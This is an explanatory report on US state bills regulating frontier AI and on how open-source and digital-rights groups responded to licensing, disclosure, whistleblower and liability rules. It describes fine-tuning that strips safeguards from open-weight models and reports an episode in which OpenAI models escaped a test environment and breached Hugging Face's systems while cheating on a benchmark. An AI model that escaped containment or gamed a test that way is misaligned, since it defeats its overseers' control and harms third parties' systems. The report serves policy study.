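# Transparency, whistleblower and liability rules for AI: do open-source and digital-rights groups oppose them less than licensing?

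## Which rules and which critics are in question?

Since 2024, state legislators in the United States have written several bills meant to prevent disasters involving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 1047, the best known of the early bills, would have barred developers from releasing some models. Many of the people who publish AI models for anyone to download opposed it. Later bills rely on milder rules, which protect employees who report dangers and require developers to publish information about risk. A third approach lets developers release what they like but holds them liable if harm follows. Whether open-source and digital-rights groups object less to these three approaches than to licensing or bans on release depends a good deal on what happens to a model after its developer publishes it.

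### Open-weight release

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep this file on their own servers. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the file online, and anyone can download it, run the model on their own hardware and modify it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, distinguishes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models published with their training data and code and no limits on use. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 fall in between, because their weights are available but their training data are not. People often loosely call such models "open source". Open-source software normally comes with a licence that places few conditions on users, whereas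 Llama's licence is restrictive. The critics still argue in the name of open source, so here "open-weight" describes the models and "open-source" describes the people who defend their release.

The benefits they cite for release are real. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a published one lets a university or small company build on work it couldn't afford to repeat. Users can adapt the model to a language its developer neglected, or run it on their own machines and keep sensitive data there. Outside researchers can also look for flaws that are hard to find through a company's interface.

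The drawback of releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Deleting a model from a hosting site stops many casual users, but people keep the copies they already have, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

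Removing the safeguards is also fairly easy. Some are separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out, and a person running the model at home can leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights. Fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples, can remove these. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless and commonly used data can also weaken safeguards accidentally.

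Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a partial remedy. The British government's AI Security Institute, the non-profit lab EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found this more than ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one version of the method failed on gpt-oss, and they think that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Saad Hossain, who led a study of such tampering, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that today's defences do not look strong enough to guarantee that a public model stays safe once others modify it.

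Some duties that are routine for a closed developer are therefore impossible for an open one. A company can watch for misuse on its own servers, block an abusive customer or withdraw a faulty model, but it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. A law that makes the original developer responsible for what others do with its model imposes a downstream duty, and much of the dispute over these bills is about whether a given clause contains one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful ends, and it records proposals both to hold such models to special requirements and to exempt them from some reporting rules.

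### Five kinds of rule

Licensing means that a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model. For example, a statute might require a company to get a permit from a state agency before any training run above a certain size. Neither SB 1047 nor its Californian successor, SB 53, contains such a scheme, although people sometimes use "licensing" for any rule that might delay a release.

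A capability restriction forbids any developer from training or releasing models above some level of ability or risk. SB 1047 had such a restriction, which would have barred developers from releasing a model if the risk was unreasonable or if the model could help someone cause critical harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis of the later bill.

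A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish specified information or report it to the state. SB 53, for instance, requires the largest developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk.

Whistleblower rules protect employees who report dangers. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing certain employees for telling the state's Attorney General that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

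Liability makes a developer pay for harm after it happens, as when the victim of a cyberattack sues the company whose model the attacker used. Under a negligence standard, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the company pays no matter how careful it was.

Most of the state rules apply only above a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, which SB 53 sets at 10^26 operations. Under SB 53, a developer above the threshold is a "frontier developer", and one that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" with heavier duties.

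People who release model weights care most about whether a rule applies before release (ex ante) or after harm (ex post), and whether it can stop a release.

| Rule | When it applies | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Ex ante | Yes, if the state refuses permission |
| Capability restriction | Ex ante | Yes, for models over the line |
| Disclosure duty | Mostly ex ante; incident reports come after the event | Not directly |
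| Whistleblower protection | At any time | No |
| Liability | Ex post | Not by law, but the prospect of claims can deter |

Liability rules may discourage open release in particular, even if the statute never mentions it. A closed developer that fears lawsuits can keep correcting its model after release, while an open developer has to accept whatever risks the model has on the day it is published. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open-source AI, argued that New York's RAISE Act would make developers liable for uses they could not control and would in effect block the release of frontier open-source models.

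A disclosure rule can also end up limiting what a company releases. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework promised never to release a model with certain abilities, the law would hold it to that promise. But the developer would have chosen that limit itself, which is very different from the state being able to veto a release.

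### Three groups of critics

"The open-source community" covers organisations with quite different interests, and who funds them is often a better guide to those interests than that label.

Community developers and model hubs make or distribute open models. Mozilla is the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, EleutherAI trains and publishes language models, and Hugging Face runs the site where much of the world downloads them. Hugging Face is a company and the other two are non-profits, but it belongs here because its business depends on other people's freedom to publish. Members of this group also care about safety. EleutherAI took part in the British research on tamper resistance, and a Hugging Face researcher, Avijit Ghosh, co-wrote the Casper paper with staff of the Center for AI Safety.

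Digital-rights groups defend privacy, free expression and the freedom of users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) work nationally, and Oakland Privacy is a Californian group. They do not sell models, and their objections to a bill may be unrelated to model weights. They do have some contact with industry. CDT's *Seating Map v1* (2023), a plan for one of its events, has places for Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, though this only shows that the companies were expected to attend and is not evidence that they fund CDT.

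Trade bodies and investors invoke open source on behalf of companies. The AI Alliance is the hardest to place because it has charitable and commercial halves. In June 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as a research and education charity and, separately, as an advocacy association, both with founding co-chairs from IBM and Meta. Membership dues pay for the association's policy work, and the top membership tier includes a seat on the policy steering committee, according to the AI Alliance Association's website. The same page lists Hugging Face as a member, alongside IBM, Meta, Intel and AMD. A letter from the Alliance may therefore represent the views of both a model hub and some of the largest technology firms.

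Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Adam Kovacevich, a former head of policy at Google, launched the coalition Chamber of Progress in 2021 (Axios, *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition*, 2021). The coalition states in its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*, that its corporate partners have no vote on or veto over its positions. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) calls itself a not-for-profit trade association, so tax status is a poor way to sort these groups.

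One letter on SB 53 shows why the sorting matters. In it, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet asked legislators to account for open-source models and for developers who modify other people's work. A community lab might well have agreed with that request. But the three groups also complained that the bill exempted developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and it is hard to imagine a small non-profit lab asking to lose its exemption.

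### How opposition is measured

Evidence about who opposes a bill comes from letters to legislators, positions entered in the legislature's records, and public statements such as blog posts. Letters are the most informative because they contain reasons. A bill can combine several measures, as SB 1047 did with its release ban, outside audits, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. A recorded "oppose" without reasons doesn't show which of these the opponent disliked.

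California's registered positions are useful, but committee rules affect which ones are listed. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026) counts "oppose unless amended" as opposition but leaves "support if amended" off the list. It also keeps an organisation's old position until the organisation sends a new letter. Other committees have different rules. The California Senate's *Letters of Support and Opposition*, which sets out another committee's rules, excludes both kinds of conditional position, and the Senate Appropriations Committee lists no positions.

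Timing also affects which positions are recorded. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee normally wants letters a week before a hearing. Its staff analysis of SB 53, for a hearing on September 11, 2025, followed amendments dated September 5, and the staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Anyone who misses the deadline can still attend the hearing. At a January 2026 hearing transcribed by CalMatters (2026), the chair allowed two witnesses a side and invited everyone else in the room to state a name, an organisation and a position. The letters are harder to obtain. A bill described in the California Policy Center's *AB 2063* (2026) would require the state to post those sent through its online portal, starting with the 2027–28 session.

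New York requires less disclosure. Lobbyists there must report which bills they work on but not which side they take, according to the watchdog group Reinvent Albany's *NY Should Report Lobbyists’ Positions on Bills, Like Other States* (2026). A bill to change this passed only the state Senate in 2026, according to its *Statement on 2026 NYS Legislative Session and Transparency, Accountability, Corporate Subsidy Bills* (2026). The evidence on the RAISE Act is therefore limited to the letters and statements that groups chose to publish.

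Several of the organisations named above appear nowhere on the SB 53 list. Their absence does not show consent, even if they fought an earlier bill, because most groups state no position on most policies. Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024) observe this in *CHORUS*, for which they collected about 13 million positions on bills in 17 state legislatures, not including California's or New York's. Their Wisconsin records cover 785 groups and 5,119 bills, which makes about four million possible pairings, and contain some 51,500 statements of support or opposition, or a little over 1 percent of those pairings.

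Hall and colleagues also found that opposition outnumbers support in public testimony, while the two are closer to balance in lobbying records. They suggest that some groups see less to gain from backing a bill in public than from lobbying for it in private, and add that a group can register as neutral to hide its real view. A group missing from the record might therefore quietly support the bill, quietly oppose it, or lack the staff to respond. If a group wrote against one bill but not the next, we can infer at most that it did not object to the second strongly enough to write, and only if we assume it had the time.

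### The main bills

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047, which combined safety duties with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.
- September 2025: Newsom signs California's SB 53, a narrower law built on disclosure and whistleblower protection.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, on safety frameworks and incident reports, which takes effect in January 2027.
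- July 2026: Illinois enacts SB 315, a third state law on frontier AI.

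## Why do open-source critics oppose licensing and limits on capabilities?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety rules. He said the scheme should exempt small companies and smaller-scale open-source projects. That September two members of the subcommittee, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Licensed developers would have had to test models before deployment and report incidents. The framework also called for disclosure and for liability when AI causes harm, so a critic could oppose licensing and still support the rest.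 Congress enacted neither proposal.

A third proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*, appeared in July 2023. This white paper, many of whose authors were connected to OpenAI and Google, called for safety standards for the most capable models. Either a regulator would penalize developers who broke the standards, or the government would license the deployment, and perhaps the development, of such models. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, reviewed the paper and replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which contains most of the objections that open-source critics still raise.

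Mozilla organised a shorter and more cautious reply that October, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, Corynne McSherry of EFF, Alexandra Reeve Givens of CDT, Yann LeCun of Meta and Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz. The statement grants that open models carry risks, warns that hasty regulation can concentrate power, and asks for better tools for regulators to monitor large AI systems. It never mentions licensing, and the signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models. A signature is therefore weak evidence of what someone thought about any particular rule, though it is good evidence that they valued openness.

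### Control after release

A permit usually covers a product that doesn't change after approval. An aircraft maker, for example, gets approval for a design and then has to build aircraft that match it. Howard argues that open-weight models cannot work this way because users can modify them. An open model could not carry the same safety guarantee as an approved closed model, even if the two were trained identically. A licence that required such a guarantee would keep open models from the frontier even if the statute never mentioned them. Critics later raised a similar objection to SB 1047's bar on release.

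But the same fact can also support checks before release, since nobody can withdraw a model afterwards. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this argument in a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website. He opposes a ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (those that come from a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). He does not specify what should happen to a model that fails.

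A regulator could fine-tune away a model's safeguards itself, measure what the model can then do, and allow release if it could do little harm. This would not require a guarantee about every future use. Howard's argument shows that a permit would burden open developers more than closed ones, but not that this would be wrong for a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

Howard also doubted that any government could enforce a licence. Thieves and insiders can copy weights, and in 2023 a rich organisation could train its own leading model for about $100 million. Howard thought volunteers might even pool their gaming computers, which a government could stop only by monitoring private machines. The rising cost of training has made such pooling less likely. Foreign developers are a bigger problem for licensing, since many of the best open-weight models now come from China and an American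 licence would not bind their developers. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese government taking part. Mike Masnick instead argues in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) that American restrictions would only lead developers to build on other countries' models.

Howard proposed regulating the use of models instead. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks first. Developers might have to publish how they built a model, much as food companies print nutrition labels. People who did harm with a model would be liable, but its developer generally would not be, unless the developer had been negligent or had clearly contributed to the harm. So a leading opponent of licensing already accepted disclosure and liability in 2023, although the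 liability would fall mainly on users rather than developers.

### Cost and concentration

Much of the cost of a permit is the same regardless of the applicant's size. If tests, lawyers and paperwork cost a hypothetical $2 million, that would be 0.2 percent of a $1 billion budget and 40 percent of a $5 million one.

Howard worries more about power than about cost. A licensing board would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world, and established companies would have a strong incentive to influence it. Their staff would have the full models while everyone else used a restricted service. Howard thinks licensing would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI progress stalls. He thinks it would do the most damage if AI becomes extremely powerful, the scenario that most worries advocates of licensing, because the gap between the few with full access and everyone else would itself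 be dangerous.

Exemptions for small developers answer the objection about cost fairly well. Altman proposed one in 2023, and the later state laws have thresholds for computation or revenue. Exemptions help labs that train small models, but they do less for labs that adapt a large company's published model, because those labs have nothing to adapt if the company decides against getting a permit. They also don't address concentration at the frontier, where the rule would still apply. Open release only partly addresses it, because many people can use and modify a published model but few of them can afford to train the next one.

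Some critics also suspect the motives of those who call for regulation. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote in July 2026 that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) quotes this and cites an anonymous source who said that leading labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for a ban every three to five months. Amodei replies that Anthropic has never advocated a ban, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers. Closed labs stand to gain from weaker competition, so their arguments deserve close examination, but those arguments could still be right.

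### Inspection by outsiders

The Joint Statement's main argument for openness is that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Nvidia organised in July and that appears on Microsoft's website, repeats this claim. It compares open-weight models to open-source software, whose flaws outsiders can find and repair, and warns that closed models may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Access also matters to researchers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

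The comparison with software works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. People who run an open-source web server want a fix when an outsider finds a security flaw, but someone who downloaded a model to attack others has no reason to install a version with stronger safeguards. The letter concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Amodei also disputes the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years. Cybersecurity may be different. The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and simulate attacks, and a company can often fix a flaw in its own software within days of finding it. The case for openness therefore looks stronger for cyber risks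 than for biological ones, so a rule that treats both alike will probably be wrong for one of them.

Researchers could get some of these benefits without a public release if developers gave the weights to selected outsiders, but developers would then choose who inspects their models.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposed settling such disputes by assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk an open model adds beyond closed models and older tools such as search engines. If a model explains how to grow a pathogen and a library book explains it equally well, the model's marginal risk is close to zero. An analyst using the method first names a specific threat and estimates the existing risk and defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make things worse and asks how hard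 the added risk would be to defend against. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier studies of misuse, they found that most had not made the full comparison. They concluded that the evidence was too thin to characterise the marginal risk, not that the risk was low.

The US government came to a similar view. In early 2024 the Commerce Department asked for comments on open-weight models, and in a joint letter Mozilla (2024) and CDT urged "great caution" about regulating their publication. That July the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at the time. It left future restrictions open and recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

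Open models have become much more capable since Howard wrote, when the best of them matched the cheaper, second-tier commercial models. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees described an American developer's September findings about the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The developer found that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer may compete with Zhipu, but the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far. The chairs say that anyone can strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

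This is the kind of evidence the marginal-risk test requires, and it favours restriction. An attacker could not get the same help from a library book as from a model that finds and exploits software flaws by itself. Another of the report's examples is harder to interpret. In September and October 2026 an attacker breached several South Korean financial institutions, reportedly with a tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Attributing the breaches to open weights would require knowing whether the attacker could also have succeeded with a closed model or older tools.

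The test has its own weakness, because people judge each new model against existing tools, which include every model already published. Ten releases could each add a little risk and pass, even if the total increase was large. Defenders of openness such as Nvidia still have a reasonable point that the risks of misuse are not unique to open models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). A model can also be dangerous without being available for public download. The same article reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark.

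### Proposals to restrict open weights in 2025 and 2026

The restrictions the Trump administration considered were aimed at Chinese models. In 2025 the Commerce Department discussed putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Few companies could give such a guarantee, so a rule framed as liability might have worked as a ban. Officials who feared harm to innovation blocked both ideas, according to Axios.

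Proposals to restrict open-weight models came back after July 16, 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that matched the best American ones in several areas. The options include sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of such models, according to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* report. The industry responded with a letter organised by Nvidia. By August 3 more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

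EFF, CDT and the digital-rights group Access Now are not on the list either, although people from all three signed the 2023 statement. The 2026 letter is largely about American competitiveness, which these groups don't usually work on, so we can infer little from their absence about their view of restrictions.

After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. Its August 2026 framework offers developers a voluntary review of closed models before release and explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

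As a middle course, Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that access to the American market could depend on passing safety tests, for open and closed models alike. If developers must pass before they can publish, this is close to licensing. It also raises a constitutional problem, because American courts are especially wary of rules that require the government's permission to publish. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but still argues that any licensing scheme for them should include free-speech protections.

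In a House report of November 20, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York say they want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight programme and an "AI bill of materials", according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. In software, a bill of materials lists a product's components. These proposals would limit where people may use certain models and require some disclosure, but American developers would not need permission to publish. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

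Licensing returned to Congress that same week. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two House proposals, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would also let the government block dangerous models. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent organisations. If these rules cover open-weight models, Howard's 2023 objections will apply almost unchanged, but the models can now do far more harm.

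## Which parts of SB 1047 did open-source critics object to?

Critics' letters about SB 1047 show which parts of the bill they objected to. Legislators revised the bill several times between March and August 2024, so two groups that seem to disagree may have been reading different versions.

### What the bill required

Both houses had passed the final text by August 29, 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the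 same conduct by a person would be a crime, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant halting the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and manage the risks, and publish a redacted version. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to add safeguards.

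Even then, the developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. The developer judged that risk itself and did not need an official's approval to release the model, but the Attorney General could sue if the developer judged badly.

The bill defined a "derivative" as a copy of a covered model, altered or not. Another company that fine-tuned the model became the developer of a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. The original developer's tests also had to account for later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Anyone planning to publish weights would therefore have had to consider what strangers could do with the model without those safeguards.

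The bill also contained:

- annual outside audits from 2026, with a redacted report for the public
- reports of safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and a yearly statement of compliance
- customer checks, under which operators of large computing clusters would identify anyone buying enough computing power to train a covered model and keep the records for seven years
- a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, to approve changes to the compute thresholds
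- protection for employees who reported dangers to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner
- a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

If a violation caused injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a $100 million training run, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and court orders. The bill voided contract terms that waived this liability or shifted it to users, so the disclaimers that open-source licences usually include would have been no defence.

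### EFF's letter of March 2024

The version that EFF (2024) addressed on March 26 was harsher. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for an April hearing, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, even after outside experts had modified it. The developer certified its conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not make the determination had to adopt safeguards, and if an unreasonable risk remained, it had to hold off training. The bill did not yet set a minimum training cost, and it covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations.

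EFF's position was "support if amended". Hayley Tsukayama, who signed the letter, wrote that asking developers to assess the risks of their systems "is good practice and should be standard". Her first objection was that the bill was vague. It defined a safety incident partly in terms of a "sustained sequence" of "unsafe behavior" without explaining either phrase. Its list of hazardous capabilities ended with other threats of comparable severity, but it did not say who would decide which threats were comparable, or how. She expected that only the richest companies could cope with rules this unclear.

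Tsukayama also objected to criminal penalties for developers whose safety determinations turned out to be wrong. This probably overstates the danger. Even the investor Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which fought the bill, conceded that perjury under California law requires a willful act, which an honest mistake is not. The March text also excused good-faith errors if the developer reported them within 30 days of completing training. Tsukayama replied that problems might take longer to appear, and she was right, especially for a model that thousands of people go on modifying.

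On downstream duties, she argued that developers can make a model safer but cannot control the people who use it. She borrowed an example from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The malicious part of a phishing email is the web page it links to, which isn't part of the model's input. The email itself is ordinary, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The example fits the harms in the bill less well. Detailed instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous don't look like a marketing email, and a developer can test whether a model produces them.

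Two more objections, about privacy and state power, applied whether or not a model's weights were published. Tsukayama opposed the customer checks because cluster operators would have to collect personal information and give records to the state on request. She also feared that officials could demand the shutdown of a model that people were using lawfully.

EFF wanted the bill amended to focus on CalCompute, which would have removed nearly everything else, so its "support" was for a different bill. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) still listed EFF and Oakland Privacy under "support if amended", perhaps only because neither had sent a new letter. EFF's own review of the 2024 session is a better guide to its final position, and there EFF wrote that it had opposed SB 1047.

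### The letter from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face

On August 8, 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author. By then legislators had dropped the determination required before training, and the bill instead required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

In the full letter, which Mozilla (2024) published on its policy blog, the three organisations called the definition of "reasonable assurance" open-ended, since it specified only that developers did not need full or practical certainty. They argued that nobody could responsibly certify the outcomes the bill addressed, just as the maker of a word processor cannot promise that no one will write a ransom note with it. They added that a developer could control users only by harming rights such as privacy. They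 objected in particular to the duty to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance, "especially" for derivatives.

The Assembly's own staff had already admitted a problem with the bill's treatment of derivative models. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had fine-tuned the model with nearly a third of the computation needed to make it a covered model. The staff cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee safety across so wide a range of fine-tuning.

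The committee's remedy was to let a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, adjust the compute thresholds from 2027. Mozilla and its co-signatories then objected to that too. They feared that start-ups, researchers and universities would soon pass the thresholds, and they wanted the statute to require the agency to update them as models proved harmless. This complaint was weaker, because the agency could not change the $100 million minimum, and few universities will spend that much on one training run. It was stronger for fine-tuning, which had no minimum cost at that point.

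They also wanted a broader definition of an open-source model. Under the bill's definition, people had to be free to modify and redistribute the model, but many developers attach conditions to their open-weight releases, as Meta does with Llama. In the June text, the term appeared in the duties of an advisory committee that would suggest evaluation guidelines and tax credits for open models. A narrow definition might have cost some developers a tax credit, which is much less serious than being responsible for derivatives.

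The letter praises CalCompute and does not mention audits, penalties, incident reports, customer checks, whistleblowers or full shutdown. The omission of shutdown is the easiest to explain. Critics had feared that developers would have to build a "kill switch" into models that other people had downloaded, but the June amendments made clear that the duty covered only derivatives the developer controlled. The committee's staff also assured the open-source community that the models it downloaded would have no such switch.

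### Free-market groups and investors

Other opponents also invoked open source, including the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Its *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* attacks a version in which developers could claim a "limited duty exemption" if they gave reasonable assurance, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capability. The signatories read this as a demand to guarantee that nobody could misuse a model. They exaggerated, since a developer without the exemption could still train the model if it took precautions. But they were right that the timing made little sense. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that developers would have to judge a model before they had one to test. The Assembly committee agreed and abolished the exemption.

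The R Street coalition accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model. But it predicted that open models near the frontier would gradually be phased out, because developers would face civil and criminal liability for acts beyond their control. It also objected to compliance costs and to the fees that would fund the Frontier Model Division.

Andreessen Horowitz went further in its August 2 letter and objected to disclosure itself. It argued that lawyers would tell start-ups to list every conceivable risk in their certifications, making them less informative. It also worried that competitors could obtain audit reports through public-records requests. Some of its other claims do not match the bill's text. For example, it wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model in any way. But the June and final versions both define a developer as someone who trains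 a covered model or fine-tunes one above the threshold, so a start-up that made small changes to a downloaded model would not be a developer.

### Comparing the letters

This table compares the letters from EFF, Mozilla and its co-signatories, and the R Street coalition. "Silent" means the letter does not mention the provision.

| Provision | EFF, March | Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, August | R Street coalition |
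|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment and safety protocol | Praised assessment, objected to vague terms | Objected to the required tests | Objected to the cost |
| Certifying that a model is safe | Objected | Objected | Objected |
| Bar on release | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Responsibility for users or derivatives | Objected | Objected | Objected |
| Full shutdown | Objected | Silent | Silent |
| Customer checks | Objected | Silent | Silent |
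| State body | Objected to its access to records | Objected to its power over thresholds | Objected to its fees and inquiries |
| Outside audits | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Penalties | Objected to criminal penalties | Silent | Objected to civil and criminal liability |
| Incident reports | Objected to the definition | Silent | Silent |
| Whistleblower protection | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| CalCompute | Praised | Praised | Silent |

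All three letters object to SB 1047's downstream duties, which would have made developers responsible for what other people do. This supports part of a natural reading of the bill, that open-source critics objected to those duties and to the bar on release, but not to disclosure.

The three letters criticize what a developer would have to show before releasing a model, but none directly criticizes the clause that bars release. In practice, the requirement and the bar are hard to separate because, as Howard argued against licensing, nobody can guarantee what others will do with published weights. R Street's prediction that open models would be phased out depends on the same reasoning. Still, the critics might have objected less to the bar if open developers could have met the requirement.

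In March and June, the bill required less disclosure than the final text does. Developers had to send their safety protocols to a state agency but did not have to publish them. EFF and the R Street coalition had no publication requirement to object to, so their silence on publication doesn't show that they accepted it. The August letter's silence on incident reports is slightly better evidence of acceptance, but people who want to change a bill concentrate on the clauses that worry them most.

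EFF did object to one kind of disclosure, the customer records that cluster operators would keep for the state. But a digital-rights group can want customers' details kept private and still want companies to reveal how they test their models. EFF also complained about incident reports, though better drafting could have resolved that complaint. The letters are therefore consistent with the view that open-source and digital-rights groups would accept disclosure about safety, but they don't establish it.

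### What the amendments changed

The June amendments made the bill stricter in some ways. The earlier text had told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models, and the committee replaced this with a plain prohibition. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before release. This was the closest SB 1047 came to licensing, since an auditor who can withhold a certificate has much the same power as a licensing board, though the staff insisted that the bill created no licensing regime. The final text kept annual audits but dropped the requirement for a certificate before release.

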